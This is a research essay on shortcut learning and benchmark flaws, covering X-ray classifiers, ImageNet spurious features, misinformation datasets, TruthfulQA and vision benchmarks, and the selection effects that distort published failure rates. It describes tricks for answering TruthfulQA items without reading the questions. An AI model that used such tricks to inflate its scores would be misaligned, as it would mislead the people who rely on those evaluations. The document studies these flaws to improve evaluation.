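| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the source hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored better on X-rays from the training hospitals but no better on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network exploited a shortcut, though the Indiana figures are less precise because that dataset contains only 39 cases of pneumonia.

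Using the original data, Zech and colleagues compared how networks performed at the hospitals they were trained on and at other hospitals. Performance was significantly worse elsewhere in three of five comparisons. In the remaining two, networks trained on data from a single hospital were tested in Indiana, where 39 cases may have been too few to reveal a drop.

The COVID-19 case is more extreme. In 2020, researchers published many networks that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of the disease existed yet, so many groups took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then predicts the label perfectly. According to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), a team at the university investigated because they suspected, from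 how the data had been assembled, that the networks were learning to recognize which collection an X-ray came from.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks using published methods. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and the negatives came from the NIH collection that Zech's team had used. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance (presumably half of their margin over chance). Networks trained on the Spanish data, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on X-rays from that dataset but poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

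The team tested other explanations, but the same drop appeared with simpler networks and in a version of the test that counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

They then tested the left-right markers, whose style differed between the collections, by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The new marker raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the opposite swap lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of them had a larger effect than the marker. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the positive collection tended to appear higher in the frame.

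DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They have good evidence that about half of it did not, since half of the performance vanished at new hospitals. The claim that real signs account for less than half depends on the networks also using cues that work at new hospitals, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. The team showed that networks can detect these cues anywhere, but not how much the COVID-19 networks relied on them.

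It's also unclear how many cases this adds to a tally of flawed models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the Washington team audited hundreds of models. Other researchers had published instructions for building their networks but not the trained networks, so the team built one representative design and varied it slightly. The variants make the finding more robust, but they are closer to one independently built model than to hundreds.

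Few of the original developers had tested their models on independent data. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reviewed work on CT scans, a related kind of image, and found only one study that had done so. That model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16%. This is a failure rate of 100%, but we can infer almost nothing about the untested models from a single test.

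### Searching ImageNet class by class

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. It has 1,000 classes, such as "hummingbird" and "freight car", with about 1,300 training photographs each. An auditor can check each class and report what proportion have a problem, not just list failures.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for features that occur alongside an object but aren't part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of Band-Aids. Their method works as follows:

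1. Take a network that its developers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input. The internal units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognize.
2. For each class, pick the five units in the second-to-last layer that contribute most to predicting it. A unit's contribution is its average activation on images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class.
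3. Show crowd workers the five photographs that activate the unit most, heatmaps of where in each photograph it responds, and copies of the photographs edited to activate it even more.
4. Ask five workers whether the unit responds to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background. If most of them choose a separate object or the background, the feature counts as spurious.

Singla and Feizi audited five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes (40%) had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were judged spurious.

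They didn't pick the 232 classes at random. To save money, they took the classes on which several networks had been most and least accurate. Such classes might have more problems than ordinary ones, but the selection seems to have made little difference. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the developers of the same approach applied it to all of ImageNet, they found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about 36% of the total.

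Singla and Feizi tested how much a network relied on these features by adding visual noise to the part of each photograph that contained the feature. An ordinary network correctly labeled 95.4% of their photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a feature of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some real one.

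These losses are probably larger than they would be on typical photographs. For each feature, the test used the 65 training photographs in the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. A network may rely heavily on water in the 65 drake photographs where that feature is strongest and much less in the rest. The comparison behind the figure of 34 is also lenient, since it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging real one.

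Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter criterion, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class by itself, with no object of that class in the picture. Their main example is the bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. Several networks label a feeder with no bird on it "hummingbird", and some pictures of bees on a feeder get the same label even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

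To find such features, they looked for combinations of units that vary together within a class. For each combination, they started from a plain gray image and altered it to activate that combination as strongly as possible. For example, if the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network was confident that it was a hummingbird, the feature was probably harmful. A machine-learning researcher looked at ten candidates per class, which took about 45 seconds a class and 13 hours in total. A second person then removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 features in 233 classes.

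| Search | Classes examined | Classes affected | Share | What counts as affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 93 | 40% | The network responds to something other than the object |
| Same approach, all classes | 1,000 | 357 | 36% | The same |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 233 | 23% | Something other than the object can trigger the class alone |

The stricter definition explains much of the gap between 36% and 23%, though the searches also used different networks and methods. None of them found everything. The earlier search missed the hummingbird's feeder and the graffiti on freight cars. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among each class's fourth and fifth most important units than among the first three, so they would probably have found others further down the list.

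Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their results on real photographs. They chose 100 of the features and, for each, collected 75 photographs that showed the feature without the object. They then measured how well a network's confidence in the class separated these photographs from true examples, where a network that ignores the feature would score 1. The network used in the search scored 0.630. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored about 0.80 to 0.88, and several first trained on larger collections scored about 0.9.

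So the shortcuts that one network used also affected others. But Neuhaus and colleagues introduced another selection effect by keeping only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, so these scores don't measure how often a network mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird.

It is a separate question how many right answers depend on these features. Neuhaus and colleagues devised a way to cancel a harmful feature's contribution to the class score without retraining the network. For the network used in the search, this raised the separation score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ImageNet's test images from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the larger modern networks, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

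Almost a quarter of the classes therefore had a harmful shortcut, yet weakening these shortcuts lost less than one right answer in a hundred. Removing them completely might lose more, because the correction left much of the reliance on them in place, especially in the modern networks. Still, the share of classes with a shortcut seems to be much larger than the share of right answers that need one.

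### Misinformation datasets

Both ImageNet searches cover one famous dataset. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) instead applied one test to many datasets used to train and test programs that tell true statements from false ones. They collected 75 datasets and examined the 36 with short claims and the 9 with paragraphs.

Thibault and colleagues' keyword check is a kind of partial-input baseline. A simple classifier predicts whether a text is true based only on which of the dataset's 40 most frequent words (excluding words like "the") occur in it. If it does much better than random guessing, the dataset fails. They skipped datasets that supply only tweet IDs or contain only false statements.

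| Type of dataset | Examined | Failed | Passed | Not checked for keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 36 | 6 | about 19 | about 11 |
| Paragraphs | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Twelve of roughly 33 datasets failed, or a little over a third. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician other than Donald Trump is labeled "false", as are tweets that mention Michigan or Pfizer. Tweets with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled "true".

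The count depends on which test is used. A second check used only the date of each text, since the true and false items in a dataset sometimes come from different periods. A dataset called Rumors passed the keyword check but failed this one. Most of the datasets contain no dates, so Thibault and colleagues couldn't run the date check on them. They also don't give an exact cutoff for failure, and a different cutoff could change whether borderline datasets pass.

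One dataset that failed both checks, the ISOT fake news corpus, was also audited because its scores seemed too high. Classifiers regularly score above 0.98 on it, which Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, thought implausible for a task that usually requires evidence from outside the text. The corpus has 21,417 real articles from a single news agency and 23,481 fake ones from other outlets. The real and fake articles share no topic labels, so a classifier that saw only the topic field had a perfect F1 score. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

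Verma deleted the obvious cues, the topic field and the agency's name, along with 6,251 duplicate articles, and the F1 score fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The rest of the cue seems to be in the general style of the writing, and a classifier still scored 0.926 after losing its 1,000 most important words. Classifiers trained on the corpus had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on another dataset, LIAR, barely above chance. LIAR contains short political claims and no news articles, so the change of genre could explain some of that drop.

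Verma's audit and the survey reached the same conclusion about ISOT. The audit adds one case to the list of failures, while the survey also recorded about 21 datasets that passed.

### What raises and lowers the published share

Auditing datasets that look suspect raises the share of flawed cases in the literature, because people usually have good reasons for their suspicions. DeGrave and colleagues knew how the COVID-19 collections were assembled, and Verma saw implausibly high scores. If such judgments are at all reliable, datasets chosen this way will be flawed more often than the rest.

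High stakes and popularity also attract auditors. Zech and colleagues chose pneumonia partly for its clinical importance, and ImageNet and ISOT are among the most widely used datasets of their kind. Auditors who find nothing at first are more likely to keep trying if the dataset is popular, though popularity doesn't make a dataset flawed. A popular dataset also matters more when counting trained models, because many models learn from it. But models can attract researchers' attention without being widely used. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent.

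A paper that finds a flaw is also easier to publish than one that finds none. These sources don't measure the size of this effect, but their negative results mostly appear in papers that also report a positive one. For example, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports on four datasets of COVID-19 X-rays. Its detectors found cues in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but none in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. If the detectors had found no cues in any of the four, the paper might have been harder to publish.

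Other effects lower the count. An audit can find only the cues that somebody thought to test or that its method can detect. The detectors for sharpness and contrast might have missed a telltale marker in the corner of an X-ray. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

Zech and colleagues give an example of how easy it is to overlook a cue. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department apart from those taken on its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The team learned only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted.

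Tests on outside data also miss shortcuts that work at every hospital, because these cause no drop in accuracy. Most datasets and models are never audited. Thibault and colleagues examined 45 of their 75 datasets, and the review of CT models found only one that anyone had tested on independent data.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 200 of 1,000 datasets are flawed, so the true rate is 20%. Auditors are fairly good at spotting suspicious cases, so they examine 30% of the flawed datasets and 5% of the clean ones. For now, assume every audit gives the right result. Audits that find a flaw are published 90% of the time, and audits that find none are published 20% of the time.

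| | Flawed | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 200 | 800 |
| Audited | 60 | 40 |
| Published | 54 | 8 |

The literature then contains 62 audits, and 54 of them (87%) report a flaw. Every published result is correct, but a reader who takes the literature as a fair sample overestimates the rate of flaws by a factor of more than four.

It's easier to see how the effects combine in terms of odds, meaning the number of flawed cases for each clean one:

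$$\frac{54}{8} = \frac{200}{800} \times \frac{30\%}{5\%} \times \frac{90\%}{20\%} = 0.25 \times 6 \times 4.5 = 6.75.$$

Selective auditing multiplies the true odds by 6, and selective publication multiplies them by 4.5. If journals published every audit, the published rate would still be 60%, because auditors would still choose suspicious datasets. If auditors chose datasets at random but publication stayed the same, the published rate would be 53%.

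The published share of failures is also a weak guide to the true rate. With the same auditing and publishing habits, the published share would be about 59% if the true rate were 5% and about 96% if it were 50%, so most published results would be failures in either case.

If audits miss half of the flaws, auditors find the flaw in only 30 of the 60 flawed datasets. They declare the other 30 clean, along with the 40 that really are clean. Authors publish 27 of the 30 audits that found a flaw and 14 of the 70 that did not. The share of published audits that report a flaw falls from 87% to 66% (27 of 41).

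This figure is closer to the true 20%, but only because two errors partly cancel. The literature has become less reliable, since 6 of its 14 clean results are for datasets that are actually flawed. A reader who instead counts every dataset as clean until somebody publishes a flaw will find 27 flawed datasets in 1,000, or 2.7%. The same 27 flawed datasets give a rate of 66% or 2.7%, depending on whether one divides by the published audits or by all the datasets.

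To correct for this, we would need to know how often flawed and clean datasets are each audited, and how often the results are published. Nobody records these rates, and we can't work out how many flawed datasets went unexamined without already knowing how many there are. This is a serious problem for the inference from classifiers to language models, because a long list of failures is compatible with a wide range of true failure rates.

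### What a random sample of audits would need

A random sample avoids the problem, because a dataset's chance of being audited no longer depends on whether it is flawed. Researchers would need to list the datasets or models they want to draw conclusions about, pick some at random before examining any, run the same tests on each one they picked, and publish every result.

They would also need to know how good their tests are. If a share $q$ of the sample fails, the true rate is

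$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f},$$

where $s$ is the share of flawed datasets that the tests catch and $f$ is the share of clean ones that they flag by mistake. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 datasets would contain about 20 flawed ones. Audits that miss half would find 10, and with $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0$ the formula gives the correct 20%.

Missed flaws also make the estimate less precise. With perfect tests, a sample of 100 would put the true rate between roughly 12% and 28%. With tests that miss half the flaws, the range would be roughly 8% to 32%, and returning to the narrower range would take about 225 audits.

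Researchers could estimate $s$ by planting known shortcuts in clean datasets and counting how many the auditors find. This would probably overestimate $s$, because people can only plant cues they have thought of, and other cues are likely to be harder to find.

The list to sample from is another difficulty, because a sample that gives every dataset the same chance would consist mostly of obscure ones. Anyone interested in the models people use would need to weight the draw by use. Auditors would also need access to the models, which DeGrave and colleagues didn't have. The work involved is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Neuhaus and colleagues screened 1,000 classes in 13 hours, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections of X-rays before training and picks out a subset for people to review.

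None of these studies drew a random sample of datasets or trained models, and no other study in this literature seems to have done so. The closest thing is an audit of everything on some list. Neuhaus and colleagues examined every class in ImageNet, so the choice of classes can't have distorted their 23%, but that rate is for one dataset and mainly one network. Thibault and colleagues checked nearly every dataset in their collection that their keyword test could handle, and a little over a third failed. These two figures and the six in ten from language inference come from studies that reported passes as well as failures, and all three are well below the near-total failure that a list of famous cases would suggest.

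## TruthfulQA and image-question benchmarks: flaws that cost almost nothing to find

Some benchmarks that developers routinely use to compare models contained flaws for years, though these were even easier to find than the flaws in ImageNet. TruthfulQA is the most relevant of these benchmarks to aligned-looking behavior, because a high score is supposed to show that a language model tells the truth.

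Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions cover health, law, politics and other subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, and a model does well if it doesn't repeat them. The best model in the original tests, answering in its own words, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. To help with grading, Lin and colleagues listed several right and wrong answers for each question, many of them paraphrases of one another. They also used these lists to make a multiple-choice version, with one right answer and several wrong ones per question. Paraphrases among the options can give away the right answer.

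### Choosing an answer without the question

In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who were working on a Google DeepMind project, described two tricks for answering TruthfulQA's multiple-choice items without knowing the question. Turner had worked through 256 of the items.

One trick is to eliminate any option that implies another, since only one can be right. For a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options were that it is about smoking weed, secretly about drug use, about smoking marijuana, or about the loss of innocence in children. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither of those options can be the only right answer, which leaves two. Turner estimates that this trick alone is enough to answer at least a quarter of the items.

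The other trick is to pick the option that differs most from the rest. One question is what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. In two of the options you fall in, and in others you drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The correct answer is the remaining option, that nothing happens.

Random guessing would get 22.4% of the items right, and always picking the odd one out would get 73%. Turner calculated that applying whichever trick left fewer options, then guessing among those, would get 79.6%. The best reported model score as of November 2024 was 80.8%. He later added that 79.6% may be slightly high, because a colleague had found a logical error in how he applied the first trick and he did not relabel the items. A safer figure is the 66.6% scored by a working program, which had a language model apply both tricks to the options without seeing the question, then chose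 at random from those left. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release.

Whether a model can use these tricks depends on how the tester presents the options. In the original procedure, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and picks the most probable one, so the model never compares the options. Later it became common to show all the options at once, which made the tricks possible on the same items.

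Kurzeja found an even simpler flaw in HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up content. In the question-answering part, labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as made-up is correct 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. This suggests that GPT-3.5 was not exploiting the shortcut, because a model that labeled long answers as made-up would have scored far higher. The link between length and falsehood is a quirk of this dataset, so a model not trained on its labels has little opportunity to learn it.

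The flaw has since spread to another benchmark. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) reports that the made-up answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items, with their labels, from HaluEval. On those items, a classifier given only six simple features of the answer, such as its length, had an AUROC of 0.971.

### Whether models used the tricks, and whether the repair worked

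Lin and colleagues responded to Turner's draft with a new version of TruthfulQA that has only two options per question. They chose each wrong answer to express the main misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether models had been using the tricks. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version than on the new one. Nearly all scored lower, and scores on the two versions were closely correlated. They concluded that models tested without examples in the prompt were probably not exploiting the flaw to a significant extent, and that past results were therefore likely valid.

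This check can rule out heavy use of the tricks but not occasional use, because random picks succeed half the time on the new version, which has two options per question. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. If it used the tricks as well as Turner and Kurzeja's program did, it would score about 87% on the old version, and the check would detect this. But if the tricks raised its success on the remaining questions only from 22% to 45%, the check would miss them, because its score on the old version would be 78%, still lower than on the new one.

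The new version can also be gamed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options of half the items, without the questions. The model then picked the right option for 83% of the other half.

That figure is hard to interpret because a model can often recognize a true answer without seeing the question. For example, "Water can be turned into wine" looks false whatever the question is. TruthfulQA is meant to measure whether a model recognizes such falsehoods, so part of the 83% may come from the intended cause.

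Namjoo and colleagues give a cleaner figure, because their six features encode no knowledge of the world. The features are whether the answer opens with a negation, its number of negations, its amount of hedging, its word count, its average word length, and the variety of its words. Using only these, the classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers in the new version as true or false, compared with 50% by chance. Without the number of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

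They point out that a question about a misconception often calls for a negative answer. The cue therefore comes partly from the choice of questions, and balancing the wording of the answers would not fully remove it. A model that habitually contradicts the questioner would look more truthful on TruthfulQA than it is, and it would answer wrongly when a surprising claim is true.

To remove the cue, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pair of answers that most helped their classifier and then retrained it. They then restored any pair they could without making the cue noticeable again, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, but a stronger classifier might still find a cue. Other researchers had tried a similar repair on HellaSwag, a benchmark on which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. They selected a subset on which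 models did worse when prompted with the options alone. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 93% on this subset and 87% on the original benchmark.

### Image questions without the image

An obvious partial-input baseline for benchmarks that ask about images is to withhold the image and see how many questions a model still gets right. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMGist* for 18 widely used benchmarks, using five of the smaller current models. Without the images, the models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Most questions in both have four options, so guessing would get about a quarter right. The researchers then discarded every item that the models got right without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no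 items, which removed 40.7% of the 23,250 items.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, report a similar result for video: models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions in popular benchmarks from the text alone. On one of these, VideoMME, GPT-5 got 48.2% right without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.2%. These figures include lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that could answer 31% of the questions from the text and guessed on the rest would score about 48%.

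To prevent this, VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. But newer models have broader knowledge and better reasoning, so they can answer some of the remaining questions without it.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. The models often described the missing images in detail, as if they could see them. These percentages include lucky guesses. If a model scores 50% on four-option questions with the images, random guessing would keep half of that accuracy, because it scores 25%.

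A second experiment in "Mirage" avoids this problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of the questions contains a lot of information about the answers, though not that the image models or the radiologists used it.

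Not every benchmark has this weakness. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a set of questions that models answered correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The paper concludes that models can't answer these questions from the text alone.

### Shortcuts and world knowledge

A model that answers without the image may be using a shortcut in the dataset or drawing on general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give examples of both. One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the wording suggests the answer "It becomes more colorful". Another asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, and anyone who knows a little about climbing would say "a rope".

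To separate the two, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model can learn from a benchmark's own questions. The procedure works as follows:

1. Test a text-only model on the questions without the images. Its score reflects what it already knows, plus guessing.
2. Split the benchmark into five parts, and train the model on the questions and answers in four of them, still without images.
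3. Test it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has served as the test.
4. Subtract the first score from the second. The gain reflects regularities in the benchmark that the model didn't know before.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | not comparable |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
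| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. GPT-4o's scores use a slightly different measure, and on VSI-Bench they cover only the multiple-choice questions.)

VSI-Bench consists of questions about the layout of rooms in videos, which its designers generated from templates. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which also uses templates, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. A model can quickly learn these regularities, which are clearly shortcuts. On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions, although GPT-4o got more than half right without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute most of this success to knowledge from GPT-4o's earlier training.

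For the benchmark's designers, both are failures because the score doesn't measure vision, but they have different consequences for how a model will behave elsewhere. A model that has learned to answer "2" will fail in a building with more furniture, but a model that estimates a refrigerator's height from what it knows about refrigerators will be about right unless the refrigerator is unusual. Counting both as shortcuts therefore overstates how much good performance is fragile. On TruthfulQA, knowledge of the world is even the intended cause of good performance.

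MMStar's designers removed questions that language models could answer without the image, then selected the final 1,500 by hand. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on the benchmark with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it.

With only three models, many such ties happen by chance. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the image-free results so that each question got another question's results. This produced ties on 17.0% of the questions. The actual rate was 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about 48 questions. The 303 also include 164 that every model got wrong both with and without the image, which might be too hard. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 of the 303.

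The number of questions that need no image could be higher, because the smallest OpenAI model in the test gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when it had no image, and it may have known the answers to some of them. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where knowledge can most easily replace a picture, and there was none in the coarse perception category. The designers' filter appears to have removed most of the shortcuts.

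None of these tests shows what a model does when it has the image. Srikanth and Rudinger pointed out the same limit for language inference. *Mirage Probes* (2026) adds that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored the image.

Degrading the image gives more direct evidence. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the pieces that models divide an image into, and scores on a popular hallucination benchmark barely fell. The models did use the images, but less than their accuracy suggested. In some cases the model's internal support for an answer weakened but the answer stayed the same, which a test that counts only changed answers would miss.

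Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning the usual answers, though the model may have used the videos whenever it had them.

### Does cheap detection reassure or alarm?

People draw opposite conclusions from how easy these flaws were to find. Optimists argue that many appear as soon as someone looks. Kurzeja's rule requires only a character count. Brown and colleagues' audit of VSI-Bench took 36 minutes on one graphics processor. Degtiarev and colleagues mostly reused results that an ordinary evaluation produces, and added one run without images for each model. If most flaws are this easy to find, researchers could check every important benchmark and miss few flaws.

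The tests also don't flag every benchmark, which is some reason to trust them. Namjoo and colleagues applied their six features to 14 benchmarks. At least eight had an AUROC of 0.578 or more, but BoolQ and PIQA had 0.525 and 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

That these flaws were so easy to find also supports a pessimistic argument. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version was in use for more than three years before Turner and Kurzeja published their tricks. By then more than 1,300 papers had cited TruthfulQA, and OpenAI had used the multiple-choice version in its technical report on GPT-4. Partial-input baselines had been well known since 2018 and were inexpensive to run, so the flaws most likely went unreported because few people looked. If so, a benchmark's good reputation and wide use are poor evidence that it is sound.

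The optimistic argument is about the share of flaws that an audit catches, while the pessimistic one is about how often anyone runs one. An easy test that could catch many flaws does no good if nobody runs it.

The optimistic argument is also weakened by a selection effect. The known flaws are mostly easy to find, but this would be true even if most flaws were hard to find, because the hard ones would still be undiscovered. The selection effects in the X-ray cases were similar, but this one acts on the flaws within a dataset as well as on the choice of datasets. That the known flaws were easy to find is therefore good evidence that checking is worthwhile, but weak evidence that it would find nearly everything.

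### What a cheap test assumes

Withholding the image works as a test because the designers have said that the answer must depend on the image. An auditor who doesn't know which part of the input should matter can't tell what to remove.

Abstention benchmarks can be flawed too. They test whether a model recognizes that it can't answer a question from the image it has, which is a useful form of honesty. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) trained probes on a model's internal activations to predict whether a question was answerable when the model was given only the text or only the image. On the MM-UPD benchmark, the probes reached 90% accuracy with the text alone and 54% with the image alone.

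Another benchmark, TUBench, had the reverse problem in its tables. Its designers had made questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a probe that saw only the image was more than 99% accurate. A probe that saw only the text scored no higher than 78% on any category of TUBench questions, so an auditor who tested only the text would have missed how easy the tables were. A model could do well on them by declining to answer whenever it saw a blank cell, without checking whether the question was about that cell.

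Asadi and colleagues found that scores without images fell when they told the model the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asking for a guess is a common way to find questions that don't need the image, so auditors who use it will miss some.

A test of honesty or harmlessness in general may have no part of the input to remove, because the intended cause is a disposition of the model. Searching a model for a hidden objective takes far more work than deleting an image.

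### Why passing a test proves little

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a dataset has a problem, but the dataset can still be flawed if the baseline fails. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two altered versions of SNLI, the language inference dataset.

In the first, they made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model given both sentences can copy the answer from the premise. The usual test, which gives the model only the hypothesis, misses this obvious flaw. Each hypothesis occurs once with every label, so the model can't do better than chance.

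A premise-only test would catch that one, so in the second version Feng and colleagues split the label between the two sentences with code words. If the premise contains code word A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F and neutral when it contains D. Other code words in the premise change which label B, F and D indicate, so neither sentence alone reveals the label. The dataset would pass both partial-input tests, although a model could get every answer right without understanding any English.

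They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong:

$$\frac{74.6 - 70.1}{100 - 70.1} \approx 0.15.$$

One premise describes a boy "smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. The model correctly answered "contradiction" from the word "camera" alone, apparently because children who face a camera in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this a flaw, since a human reader seems unable to infer anything about crying from "camera". But people do usually smile for photographs, so some of the 15% may be weak but legitimate inference. A hypothesis-only test would not detect the model's reliance on "camera", because the word is in the premise.

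The same limit applies to other low-effort tests. Namjoo and colleagues' six features gave an AUROC of only 0.591 on SNLI, though a classifier that sees only the hypotheses can reach about 70% accuracy on the dataset's three labels. Someone who used only those features would have greatly underestimated the problem.

Running more tests helps, but Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use. Anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have rules that solve the task, and would not need to train a model.

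### Estimating what two audits missed

Auditors who can't list every possible flaw may still be able to estimate how many they have missed by comparing the results of two searches. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migration. Others have used it to count waterfowl and check literature searches. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to software bugs.

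Suppose two teams audit the same collection of datasets. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) Together they have found 50 different flaws. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws there are, its 30 finds imply a total of 60. In general, with $N_A$ and $N_B$ for the numbers that each team found and $N_{AB}$ for the number that both found,

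$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

So about ten flaws remain undiscovered. Webster and Kemp's refined formula puts the number at 11.6, with a standard deviation of about 6.

The estimate assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Auditors who use similar methods tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If both teams relied mainly on text-only baselines, they might have shared 28 flaws instead of 20. The formula would then give a total of about 43 flaws, of which the teams would already have found 42, so the search would look almost complete.

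The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Webster and Kemp warn that it fails most badly when some items are much harder to find than the rest. Suppose the datasets contain another 40 flaws like the split code words, which neither team's methods can detect. The teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 in common, so the formula would still give 60 when the true total is 100.

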